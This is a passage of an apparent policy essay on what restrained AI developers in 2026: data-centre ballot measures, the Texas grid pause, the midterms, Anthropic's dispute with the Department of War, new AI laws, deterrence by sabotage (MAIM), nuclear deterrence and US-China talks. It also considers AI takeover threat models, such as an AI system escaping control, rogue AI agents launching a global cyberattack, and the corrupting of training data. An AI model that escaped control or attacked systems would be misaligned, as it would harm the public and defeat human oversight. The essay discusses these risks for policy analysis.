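Opponents of data centres did even better in elections. On 3 November 2026, voters sided with them in 40 of 41 local contests, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026). Voters approved five full bans, 12 partial bans and three six-month moratoriums, among other measures. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposed review requirement. Nine of the 40 results were non-binding.

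Most of the binding measures apply to future projects. Ohio had more measures on the ballot than any other state, and 80% of voters in the city of Trenton supported a ban on data centres above 25 megawatts. But Ohio has more than 200 projects planned or under construction, and WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026) reports that projects with permits will largely go ahead.

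The restrictions could even help companies that already have data centres. The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* explains that state law often protects existing approvals and existing sites may become more valuable because they will face less new competition. A leading developer with plenty of computing power might therefore lose less than a rival that was still trying to build, and its lead could grow even if local opposition slowed the whole industry.

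A statewide ban would be harder to avoid. Legislators in 14 states proposed moratoriums in early 2026, and Maine came within one House vote of passing the first. Campaigners in Ohio are collecting signatures to add a ban on large data centres to the state constitution.

### What happened in Texas

Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, said in 2025 that the state would be the "epicenter of AI development". On 3 August 2026 he ordered an audit of every data centre seeking to connect to the state's grid (Cobler, 2026, *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them*). The grid operator, ERCOT, responded the same day by pausing its first group study of large electricity users and barring new data centres of 75 megawatts or more from switching on.

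One governor halted grid approvals in an afternoon, and this worked because the companies could not go ahead without them. Few other checks on AI developers have worked that quickly. England, by comparison, took 22 months to get from the Swing riots to the Reform Act.

It is less clear how much the pause restrained anyone. Industry leaders praised the audit, and *Data center audit lacks specifics* (Cobler, 2026) reported that policy experts doubted it would do much to curb growth. In September Abbott also told the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing permits for data centres. According to *Voters fiercely reject data centers* (Nazzaro and Frazin), the advocacy group Public Citizen then found that some permits were still being issued, and the state had to shut down its automatic permit system.

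The regulator began issuing permits again on 16 November. But The National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* found no public sign by 28 November that ERCOT had lifted the pause on grid approvals. ERCOT's reports on the audit are due by 10 December.

Abbott's order covered a queue of more than 1,800 requests, mostly from data centres, for over 474 gigawatts of power. That is about five times Texas's record demand, but many of the projects were never likely to happen. In September ERCOT put 204 projects, with 66 gigawatts of demand, in its top tier and excluded 373 projects, with 302 gigawatts, from the first study.

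Abbott lost the November election to the Democrat Gina Hinojosa, who had said his pause was a pause in name only. She promised to stop approving data centres until the legislature protected households from higher electricity prices and gave communities more say. Zeitlin's *What a Bluer Texas Means for Energy and Data Centers* cites an estimate that Texas has 25 gigawatts of projects under construction and another 4.6 gigawatts with permits. One investor pointed to an interview in which Hinojosa said her moratorium would not affect projects with permits.

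Investors still expected the election to hurt the AI industry. In the days that followed, shares in the construction company Sterling Infrastructure fell by 32%, while shares in the power producer Vistra and the data centre company CoreWeave each fell by about 19%. Shares in Elon Musk's SpaceX, which also develops AI models, fell by 12.5%. The companies that build, power and rent out data centres saw the largest falls, so the damage to the leading AI developers may be smaller and come later.

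### Was AI an issue in the 2026 elections?

Democrats campaigned on data centres in 2025, when they won the governorships of Virginia and New Jersey and seats on Georgia's utility commission. Goldman (2025), in *The under-the-radar factor that helped Democrats win*, suggested that the issue might prove unexpectedly important in the 2026 midterms. Opposition to data centres rose from 49% in a poll early in 2026 to 61% that summer, according to PBS's *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms*.

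Polls differ on whether AI decided many votes. Puck's *June 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026) asked voters to choose their most important issue from a list, and few chose AI. Mills (2026) reports a similar result from the Republican polling firm Cygnal after the election in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*. The issue looked much bigger in NBC's exit poll, which asked about data centres and AI directly.

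| Poll | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Puck, June | Most important issue | AI 1%, cost of living 29% |
| Cygnal, November | What drove your vote? | AI 1%, the lowest of all the options |
| NBC, November | How much did data centres matter to your vote for Congress? | "Crucial" 23%, "major" 33% |
| NBC, November | Would you oppose a new data centre in your community? | Yes 76% |
| NBC, November | Will AI do society more harm or more good? | More harm: two-thirds |

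The results are compatible. A voter whose main worry is the cost of living may dislike data centres because of the electricity bill, but would appear in the first two polls as not caring about AI. The NBC figures, by contrast, probably overstate how much people care, since people readily agree that an issue matters when a pollster names it. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, said at the *Newsweek* event that Mills covered that voters felt the world was changing faster and that they had less control over it, rather than being angry about any one thing AI did.

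Politicians acted as if the issue mattered. The Republican Senate campaign committee warned that data centres were an "anchor hanging around" the neck of Jon Husted, the party's candidate in Ohio, who then lost. Democrats won control of Congress, and Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, says opposition to data centres helped shape key races. But voters were also unhappy about the economy, fuel prices and corruption, so Democrats would probably have done well anyway. The result in Texas is especially hard to interpret because both candidates for governor had turned against new data centres by election day.

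This kind of support gives politicians a reason to restrain AI companies, but perhaps not to make it a priority. When asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, respondents to the Cygnal poll put AI companies alongside health insurers and drug makers, so a Congress with limited time might start with the insurers.

### What did the industry's money buy?

Two networks of super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited sums independently of candidates, fought over AI policy. Leading the Future wants light federal regulation, and its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investor Marc Andreessen. Public First wants stricter rules, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic gave it $1 million. According to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, Leading the Future spent at least $54 million and Public First more than $63 million.

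Of Leading the Future's 48 candidates, 41 won, compared with ten of Public First's 17, but many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, analysed federal records a few days before the election and found that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Campaign finance experts took this as a sign that the groups knew how unpopular AI had become.

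The most expensive fight was over Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law and ran in a Manhattan Democratic primary for Congress. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him. He lost even though Public First spent $15 million to support him, so money alone doesn't explain the result. But the attack on Bores also mobilised supporters of AI safety, and OpenAI's employees objected so strongly that Brockman dropped a planned donation of $25 million.

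Individual donors spent far more than either network. Musk put more than $445 million into the elections. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* estimates that about $224 million of it went to Texas, where Republicans lost nearly all the statewide races. Donors can also back a winning candidate who disagrees with them on AI. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the next governor of Florida, who then came out in favour of state AI rules that its funders opposed.

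Money may be more useful for blocking laws than for winning elections. A federal AI law must pass the House, win 60 votes in the Senate and get the president's signature, so an industry group can stop one by winning over a minority of senators. Supporters of regulation have the harder job, and they also depend on money from the industry. Anthropic has given millions of dollars to a nonprofit linked to Public First, on condition that none of it is spent on elections. Part of the funding for the campaign to regulate AI developers therefore depends on rivalry between them, and that money could disappear if one company left the others behind.

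### Anthropic and the Department of War

Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, and was the first leading AI company to put its models on classified networks. It refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. When the department demanded that it allow "all lawful use", Anthropic still refused, and in February 2026 President Trump and Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced that they would remove the company from the federal supply chain.

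The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* reports that Hegseth formally declared Claude a "significant supply chain risk" on 3 March. The department gave itself 180 days to remove Anthropic's products and told its contractors not to use them in military work. Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two laws.

Anthropic won the first case. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that one of the laws applied only when an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert a system, which did not describe a company openly enforcing its contract terms. She found that officials had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for criticising the government, as Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* reports.

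Anthropic lost the second case on 25 September, by two votes to one, in the federal appeals court in Washington. The other law covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority decided that Anthropic had manipulated Claude by training it not to perform certain tasks, and that the company's motives did not matter. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, the judges accepted that the department could reasonably worry that a weapon system might "fail to engage".

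Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She argued that Congress had wanted to protect the government from sabotage by foreign adversaries, and that under the majority's reading a contractor would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being officially labeled a security threat.

The ruling makes training AI systems to refuse to help with a coup a less promising safeguard, because it lets the Department of War treat such training as grounds for a ban. A company that wanted military contracts would have a reason not to do it.

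Anthropic kept control of its own model but lost its say over how the American military uses AI. Google signed a deal with the Pentagon instead, and Alex Turner resigned over it. The government gained more freedom to use AI as it liked, and Anthropic's customers went to its competitors.

### Laws, investigations and a voluntary accord

New York's RAISE Act, which Bores wrote, requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. They have had to register since November 2026, and the other duties begin on 1 January 2027. The law will help outsiders notice dangers, but it leaves developers free to build more powerful systems.

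The European Union has stronger powers. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand information, run its own evaluations of a model and, in serious cases, order a company to withdraw the model from the European market. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue, or about 11 days' worth. A fine of that size might not deter a company that expected to dominate the world economy, and losing European customers would probably matter more. The EU has already postponed the Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028.

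An official at the US Federal Trade Commission confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. The agency can force companies to hand over documents, which could help the public find out what they have been doing. But an investigation doesn't limit the companies until it leads to a lawsuit or a settlement.

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Outside auditors could still find something that executives would rather hide, if the companies give them enough access.

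### Did the developers become less powerful?

Meanwhile, the companies' revenue grew very quickly. OpenAI's annualised revenue (its current monthly revenue times twelve) passed $20 billion in 2025 and $40 billion by August 2026, according to The Business Times. Reuters reported that OpenAI was worth $852 billion in March and was trying to raise money in September at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion.

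Anthropic did well despite its fight with the government. Reuters, citing one source, put its annualised revenue above $65 billion at the end of July, five months after Trump and Hegseth announced the ban. The $200 million contract was worth about 0.3% of that, even if all of it is counted as one year's income. The ban on contractors could cost more, because many large companies do some military work.

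Revenue is a poor measure of some kinds of power. The developers became less popular in 2026, and their money did not stop voters from electing politicians who had campaigned against them. Opposition may also have slowed their growth. But a company that can double its revenue in a year has little financial reason to change course, and can easily afford lawyers, lobbyists and higher electricity prices.

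The opposition has most clearly affected where and how fast companies can build data centres. That could matter a great deal if progress depends on ever larger ones, but it would matter less if automated research allowed a developer to make much better models with the chips it already had.

### Has the power moved to the government?

A government that coerces or takes over an AI developer may simply transfer the developer's power to the head of the executive, which is the main objection to relying on governments as a check. If Anthropic had given in, the government would have gained a tool for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, while Congress, the courts and the public would have gained no new control over either. The president already commands the army and the federal police, so adding AGI to those powers could be more dangerous than leaving it with the company.

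Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research, welcomed the appeals court's decision because it meant that no private company would put its opinions "in the chain of command". The government's argument is reasonable, since voters can remove a president but not the head of Anthropic, and it would be odd if a company could decide which wars its country may fight. But this supports limits that the legislature sets and everyone has to obey, and doesn't show that the executive should decide alone.

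Banning Anthropic was also very different from nationalising it. The government stopped buying a product it could replace, because other companies offered models that were about as good. If only one company had AGI, a ban would deprive the army of the best system available, while the company would keep all its other customers. Officials would then have more reason to force the company to cooperate, or to take it over. The events of 2026 are therefore weak evidence of how a government would treat a developer with no close rivals.

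The usual reply to the objection is that courts, legislatures and states would remain separate from the executive. All three showed some independence in 2026, when Judge Lin ruled against the government, states passed AI laws that the White House disliked, and voters gave control of Congress to the opposition.

However, Judge Lin's ruling came almost six months after Hegseth's declaration, and a delay like that would matter more if automated research sped up AI progress. Judges also tend to defer to the executive on national security, and they would find it harder to review a classified project than a public dispute over a contract.

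States can act faster, as Texas did, but the federal government can oppose them. In a December 2025 executive order, Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. A federal AGI project could also build on federal land, where towns and states have much less say, although it would probably still need electricity from the grid.

Congress is the strongest of the three on paper. A new law would need the president's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses, but either house can issue subpoenas or refuse to fund a project with a simple majority. Senator Ed Markey has promised so many subpoenas that technology companies will have to "plant new forests" for the paper. A subpoena can make executives and officials testify about what their systems can do and whose orders the systems follow, though it can't stop a training run. Congress would need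 that information before deciding whether to cut off funding.

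## Would rival states attack or sabotage the leader?

Congress can question an American AI company, and American voters can replace the politicians who regulate it. Foreign governments can do neither, but they have spies, hackers and missiles. If one believed that the leading project would soon let its owner dominate everyone else, it might try to wreck the project while it still could. This would be a preventive attack, one made to stop a rival from becoming stronger later.

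### Why a promise might not be enough

War destroys things that both sides want, so two governments can usually find a settlement that each prefers to fighting. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), by the political scientist James Fearon, explains why rational governments might still fight. One reason is the commitment problem. A state that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise not to use its future strength, because nobody will be able to hold it to the promise.

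Suppose two states have to divide something worth 100. Each has an even chance of winning a war, and the war would cost each of them 10, so each expects 40 from fighting. An even split would give them 50 each. But suppose one of them will soon have a technology that raises its chance of winning to 95%. The other would then expect 5 − 10 = −5 from fighting, so it would do better to surrender everything. If it foresees this, it will attack now, because 40 is better than nothing. The rising state would prefer to avoid the war by promising an even split, but once it had the technology, it would have no reason to keep that promise.

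Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, apply this reasoning to superintelligence, arguing that an American promise to use it only for peaceful purposes would not reassure Russia, for example. Inspections, which could help in a trust dilemma, are less useful here because an inspector can find out whether a state is building superintelligence but not what a later government will do with it.

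### When would an attack pay?

A simple model of the decision has four quantities:

- *s* is the chance that the attack stops the project.
- *b* is how likely the attacker thinks it is that the lead would be decisive.
- *L* is the loss the attacker would suffer if the lead were decisive.
- *C* is the cost of attacking, including the risk of escalation.

An attack pays when

*s* × *b* × *L* > *C*.

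Suppose *L* is 100, *C* is 30 and *s* is 0.6. A government that is 90% sure the lead would be decisive expects an attack to save it 0.6 × 0.9 × 100 = 54, which is more than *C*, so it attacks. A government that is only 40% sure expects to save 24, which is less than *C*, so it holds back. The decision changes at 50%, even if the project is the same.

Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, argues in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that leaders' expectations about AGI matter more for peace than how close it really is or what it could do. Sarah Kreps therefore worries most about a long period in which nobody knows what rivals have built, and thinks a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage replies in the same collection that speed is itself dangerous, because it leads companies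 and countries to neglect safety.

A rival may also fear that the leader will lose control of its AI. If the rival sees a 40% chance of a decisive lead and a further 20% chance of a disastrous loss of control, *b* is in effect 0.6, and the attack in the example becomes worthwhile. The leader could try to reassure its rivals by proving that its systems obey it. But this might only replace one fear with the other, since an obedient superintelligence would be a more useful weapon.

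Governments also have cheaper options than missiles, such as covert sabotage. Suppose sabotage costs 5 but has only a 20% chance of stopping the project. The table shows the expected gain from each kind of attack, with *L* still at 100.

| Attacker's belief that the lead would be decisive | Covert sabotage (*s* = 0.2, *C* = 5) | Missile strike (*s* = 0.6, *C* = 30) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | −1 | −18 |
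| 40% | 3 | −6 |
| 60% | 7 | 6 |
| 90% | 13 | 24 |

On these numbers, a government would begin sabotage once it was more than 25% sure, and would prefer missiles only above about 63%. Mueller similarly warns that an attack with little downside may be tempting even if it will probably fail. The attacker may also expect to escape blame for a cyberattack or an industrial accident, but hardly for an air raid. Attacks small enough to hide may also do less damage, though, and might delay a project by only a few months. That could still be worthwhile for a country only a few months behind.

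China might have good reasons not to attack. Mueller suggests that its leaders might be content to let the United States reach AGI first, then steal or copy the results and put them to better use. Sabotage would destroy the research they hoped to copy. They might also doubt that the US government could control a private company's AGI, which would lower *b*.

The leader can try to change each side of the inequality. It can lower *s* by protecting its data centres and spreading its work across several sites, and raise *C* by threatening retaliation. It can also share the technology or its benefits, so that rivals have less to fear from its success. Protection is expensive, and may achieve little if the attacker can choose a weaker target, such as a power station or a researcher. The threatened retaliation has to be worse than losing some data centres, because a state that is losing the race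 might sacrifice its own AI industry to cripple the leader's.

A motive for war is also not enough to cause one. In a 2025 article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Zachary Burdette, Mueller and two RAND colleagues considered six ways AI could cause the next big war and concluded that it probably won't.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), would use the threat of sabotage as a deterrent. It comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer. They argue that if a state tried to gain a monopoly on superintelligence, rival great powers would disable the project before it was finished. A state that succeeded could dominate all the others, and one that lost control of its AI would put everyone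 in danger.

They describe a ladder of increasingly severe actions:

1. Espionage against a developer's staff, devices and internal messages.
2. Covert sabotage, such as corrupting training data or making chips fail more often.
3. Open cyberattacks on data centres or the power plants that supply them.
4. Physical attacks on the same targets.
5. Wider hostilities, including threats against targets that have nothing to do with AI.

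Hendrycks and colleagues think that states would rarely need to go beyond cyberattacks. Training runs are unpredictable even without interference, so a saboteur could make a model turn out badly without anyone being sure there had been an attack.

They also doubt that a state could protect its project. Data centres above ground cannot withstand hypersonic missiles. An underground site would take three to five times as long to build, could cost several hundred billion dollars and would be very difficult to cool or enlarge. Rivals could sabotage it during construction, and it would remain exposed to hackers and disloyal employees.

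Under MAIM, a state threatens to stop a rival's AI project, whereas under nuclear deterrence it threatens to retaliate after an attack. A state following MAIM can act without proving that the rival has harmed it. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to American action against Iran's nuclear programme.

Hendrycks and colleagues claim that MAIM already describes the leading AI powers' situation. This is partly true, since frontier projects are vulnerable and governments have strong reasons to spy on them. But deterrence also requires a state to expect an attack if it goes too far. Hendrycks and Khoja concede that few people yet regard building superintelligence as a serious escalation, although they expect this to change. Leading companies openly say they want to automate AI research, which suggests that fear of foreign sabotage has not deterred them so far.

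The proposal includes several measures to make the standoff safer. Governments would build data centres far from cities, agree not to fortify them, and tell each other which actions might provoke sabotage. They would also allow inspections, perhaps by AI systems that could check a facility and report only whether it was complying. Hendrycks and colleagues want the standoff to delay superintelligence while states work out a safer way to build it. They do not expect the standoff to last for decades.

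### Would the threat of sabotage deter anyone?

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, object that a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it may as well continue. Suppose superintelligence is worth 100 to a state, the project costs 10, and a rival has a 60% chance of stopping it. Continuing is then worth 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30, so the threat of sabotage does not deter the state. To deter it, the rival would need a better than 90% chance of stopping the project.

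Sabotage is more likely to succeed if several states are willing to attack. If three rivals each had an independent 60% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 94%, which would be enough to deter the project. However, few states have the skills to sabotage a well-defended AI project, and those that do might overlook the same weaknesses.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would be useful even against a state that refused to stop. That state would have to spend money on protection and might avoid the most provocative research. If it rejected inspections and kept going despite minor sabotage, other governments would learn how serious it was. This is a reasonable argument that MAIM would slow a race, but a weaker argument that it would prevent anyone from winning.

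*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a later essay by one of the three RAND critics, argues that the threat is not credible because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja think hitting far fewer targets would be enough, because most AI companies have poor security and the supply chain for advanced chips is so fragile that a powerful state could block it for months or years. But an attack on the supply chain would do little to stop a project that already had the chips it needed.

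Governments would also need to know when to attack. According to the essay, there is no obvious threshold, and intelligence about a rival's progress probably would not be reliable enough to justify starting a war. Hendrycks and colleagues propose fully autonomous AI research as the line that nobody may cross. Hendrycks and Khoja add that a vague line can still deter people. For example, American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack, and no state has tested exactly how destructive it would have to be.

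The comparison is limited because everyone would notice if the American power grid went down, whereas a company could move from AI-assisted to autonomous research without any visible change to its buildings. Even METR, which had Anthropic's cooperation, warned that its index might exaggerate how much the company's models had improved. A foreign spy agency would probably know less, and might attack a harmless project or overlook a dangerous one.

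The leader might also finish before anyone could stop it. David Abecassis, another critic, argues that autonomous research could produce superintelligence within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections say months to years, which would leave plenty of time to disrupt the research. But rivals couldn't respond until they found out, which could be months after the research became autonomous. Governments would then still have to agree on what they had seen and choose a response, and they might not have time for a second attempt if the first failed.

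Hendrycks and Khoja's most persuasive reply is that many of these problems would exist without MAIM. States would still have reasons to sabotage each other's projects and poor information about those projects. Talking about these dangers beforehand could prevent some mistakes, but it could also make sabotage seem more acceptable, so that governments resorted to it earlier.

### Could sabotage protect the leader instead?

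The leader could use the same methods against its rivals. Mueller, citing a 2025 paper by his RAND colleagues Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash, notes that a state that already had AGI might launch preventive attacks to preserve its advantage. It would probably also be better at such attacks, because its AI might find more vulnerabilities in rival data centres and leave fewer traces, which would raise *s* and lower *C*. Attacks could therefore help the leader lock in its position later in a race, even if the threat of them restrained it at the start.

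In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, RAND researchers Frelinger and Mueller (2026) have since proposed an alternative that relies less on sabotage. They advise the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and develop defences against rivals' AI-enabled weapons. The strategy draws on the measures that stabilised the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War. It is meant to avoid a disaster on the way to AGI, whichever country gets there first, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

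Greater resilience lowers *s* in the inequality. If the chance of a successful strike fell from 0.6 to 0.3, even a government 90% sure of a decisive lead would expect to lose 30 by striking and save only 27. Good defences against AI-enabled weapons would lower *b* and *L*, because the country that came second could still protect itself.

Hendrycks and colleagues want AI projects to remain vulnerable and regard fortifying them as a provocation, whereas Frelinger and Mueller want the American industry to be able to survive an attack. Such resilience might make war less likely, but it would also weaken a restraint on the leading developer if rivals could not develop equally good defences. China would have to trust that the United States was protecting its data centres only to avoid a war, which raises the commitment problem again.

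### Would nuclear retaliation still work?

A lead can be decisive against a nuclear power only if it overcomes that power's ability to retaliate. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish such a lead from "subnuclear dominance", in which a state could overwhelm its rivals in other ways but would still have to fear their nuclear weapons.

Fearon argues in his chapter of the 2025 collection that AGI will probably not overcome nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power can destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army, so a much weaker state can make itself too dangerous to invade. North Korea has a tiny economy and less than a tenth of the US population, but its nuclear weapons make an American invasion very unlikely. A country with AGI would still face this obstacle even if its economy grew explosively.

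To overcome nuclear deterrence, a country would need to destroy all of its enemy's nuclear weapons at once or build an almost perfect defence. A first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and hidden stockpiles. Suppose an enemy has 200 weapons and the attacker has an independent 99% chance of destroying each one. The chance that at least one survives is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. Even with a 99.9% chance of destroying each weapon, the chance that at least one survives is about 18%.

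Fearon adds that the attacker could never test the whole operation, so it could not reliably estimate these chances. The enemy could make the task harder by using decoys, moving its weapons at random, or improving its arsenal once it saw the danger. A missile defence would face similar problems, and an enemy could try to deliver weapons another way.

The independence assumption could be misleading if a single cyberattack disabled the systems that control all 200 weapons. Fearon expects states to respond by disconnecting those systems from outside networks, and thinks most such disruption would be temporary. The attacker would still have to destroy the enemy's weapons or overthrow its government before it recovered.

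Hendrycks and colleagues take the possibility of a decisive breakthrough more seriously. They suggest that AI might make submarines visible, locate mobile launchers, greatly improve missile defence, or discover weapons nobody has imagined. Fearon thinks this kind of argument can justify almost anything. If superintelligence could do whatever the laws of physics allow, he argues, people could not safely trust even their own government with it, and racing to build it would make no sense. But he admits he has no answer to an AI that could quickly brainwash or blackmail a country's leaders.

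The dispute is partly about how much time rivals would have to respond. Fearon points out that even a brilliant weapon design still requires factories, and an army then has to learn how to use the weapon. A very fast intelligence explosion might shorten that delay, but a defender with somewhat weaker AI could also use its AI to protect its weapons. Fearon's argument applies best to new physical weapons and less well to cyberattacks or persuasion, which need no factories.

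If Fearon is right, nuclear weapons would limit the first developer's power even if no one attacked its data centres. Rivals would also have less reason to attack preventively, because the developer's lead would not be decisive. But leaders might not know that he was right. Brundage warns that a state might feel it had to strike first if it believed it was about to lose its nuclear deterrent. It could feel this even if it were mistaken.

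Nuclear deterrence would protect some countries much better than others. Fearon accepts that AGI could help a state defeat an opponent without nuclear weapons, or seize disputed territory that a nuclear power would not risk nuclear war over. Nuclear deterrence also could not stop a company from taking over its own government.

### What war games have found

There has never been a race to AGI to study, so researchers have used games to simulate one. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), by Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues, draws on the experience of facilitators who ran 43 games of *Intelligence Rising*, a role-playing game about the future of AI, over four years. In these games, races tended to be destabilising. Players often reached international agreements, but these did not always hold, and cybersecurity strongly influenced how the games developed.

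These observations fit the idea that a leader would have to worry about theft and sabotage, but they do not measure how often real governments would attack. The designers decide in advance which actions are available and how well they work, and players do not have to live with the consequences of a war. The observations are also patterns that facilitators noticed, not results from a controlled experiment.

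RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise from the organization's "Day After AGI" series. Participants played senior members of the US National Security Council and had to recommend to the president a response to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. One of the main lessons was that the government would need to establish who or what was responsible before it could shape an international response.

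The exercise was about a loss of control rather than an attack on a rival's AI project, but in either case a government could misidentify the cause. It might mistake an escaped AI system for a foreign attack and retaliate against an innocent state, or blame a rogue AI for an attack by a foreign state. Governments could avoid both mistakes more easily if they could contact each other quickly and had some reason to believe what they heard.

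### What have the United States and China agreed?

The two governments began to create such a channel in September 2026. Their negotiators discussed AI during trade talks shortly before Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). The White House then announced a communication channel for incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on AI's risks and benefits. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the dialogue was due to meet by November.

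Both governments meant the U.S.-China talks to cover AI in general, not only superintelligence. President Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, and China's State Council called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which describe almost the same arrangement apart from the name. The two countries will hold talks and set up a channel for incidents, but neither accepts a limit on what it may build. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue that Washington and Beijing need to make a habit of talking before an emergency.

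Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent set out broader aims before Trump met Xi again in Shenzhen in November. According to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, he wanted the two sides to prevent misunderstandings, share good practices for testing advanced models, keep human judgement in control and alert each other to serious incidents.

The leaders met on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) compares his account with a less specific one from China's state news agency, Xinhua. Xinhua reported that Xi said the countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control.

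VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the understanding did not appear in any written statement after the talks. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) says neither government has explained how it would work or be monitored. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told VOA that commanders under pressure might come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless governments clearly defined which decisions people had to make. An officer who approved every recommendation within seconds would technically comply with the agreement but provide little protection.

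Human control over weapons would also do little to slow a race to AGI, because a country could keep people in charge of every missile and still develop an AI that gave it a decisive advantage. The incident channel is more useful for preventing a mistaken war, because it could help a government explain that an AI system had acted without its permission. Whether the other side believed this would depend on what evidence the government could offer.

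Competition continued alongside the talks. On 16 November, three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, including those rented in foreign data centres. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that Bessent described America's technological lead as its best defence against dangerous Chinese models. China could see the same lead as a reason to fear the United States. The restrictions may keep China too weak to win the race, but they could also convince its leaders that sabotage is their only remaining option.

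A stronger agreement would have to cover the development of AI itself. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, explain that ordinary arms control would be difficult because military and civilian AI are often the same technology, so inspectors would need access to both military and commercial secrets. They propose a "cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military systems easier to tell apart from civilian ones, for example through separate hardware or digital markings. This might reduce the fear of a surprise, but it would also give a few governments and companies more control over everyone else's access to AI.

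Meanwhile, military contacts have grown. Officials discussed crisis communications in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and a working group on avoiding dangerous encounters met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November. According to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026), work on a memorandum about preventing accidents has been slow, partly because American officials disagree about it.

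Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's head of policy, said at the start of December that the United States did not want to strangle China or change its regime, and that he thought the Chinese understood this. He also said the United States would insist on a favourable balance of power in the region. Even if Chinese leaders believe him, they would have to consider what a later American government might do if it had superintelligence and China did not.

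## How often have rivals stopped a state with a technological lead?

Soviet leaders had a similar worry in the late 1940s, that whatever President Truman promised, a later American president might use a weapon they lacked. The American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949 is the closest historical parallel to a lead in AGI, and no rival ended it by force. Other evidence comes from research on whether states combine against the strongest among them, and from several attacks on nuclear sites and data centres. These cases are too few and too different to calculate how often rivals succeed, but they suggest which kinds of resistance work.

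### What limited the American nuclear monopoly?

The United States had very few bombs at first. The US Department of Energy's declassified count, *DOE Fact Stockpile 1993*, gives lower numbers than the historical statistics Gartner compiled in *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*. The Soviet figures come from *GLOBAL NUCLEAR STOCKPILES, 1945-2009*, a list on the website of CNDP, an Indian disarmament coalition.

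| Year | US bombs (Department of Energy) | US bombs (Gartner) | Soviet bombs (CNDP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 | 0 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 | 0 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 | 0 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 | 1 |
| 1950 | 299 | 369 | 5 |

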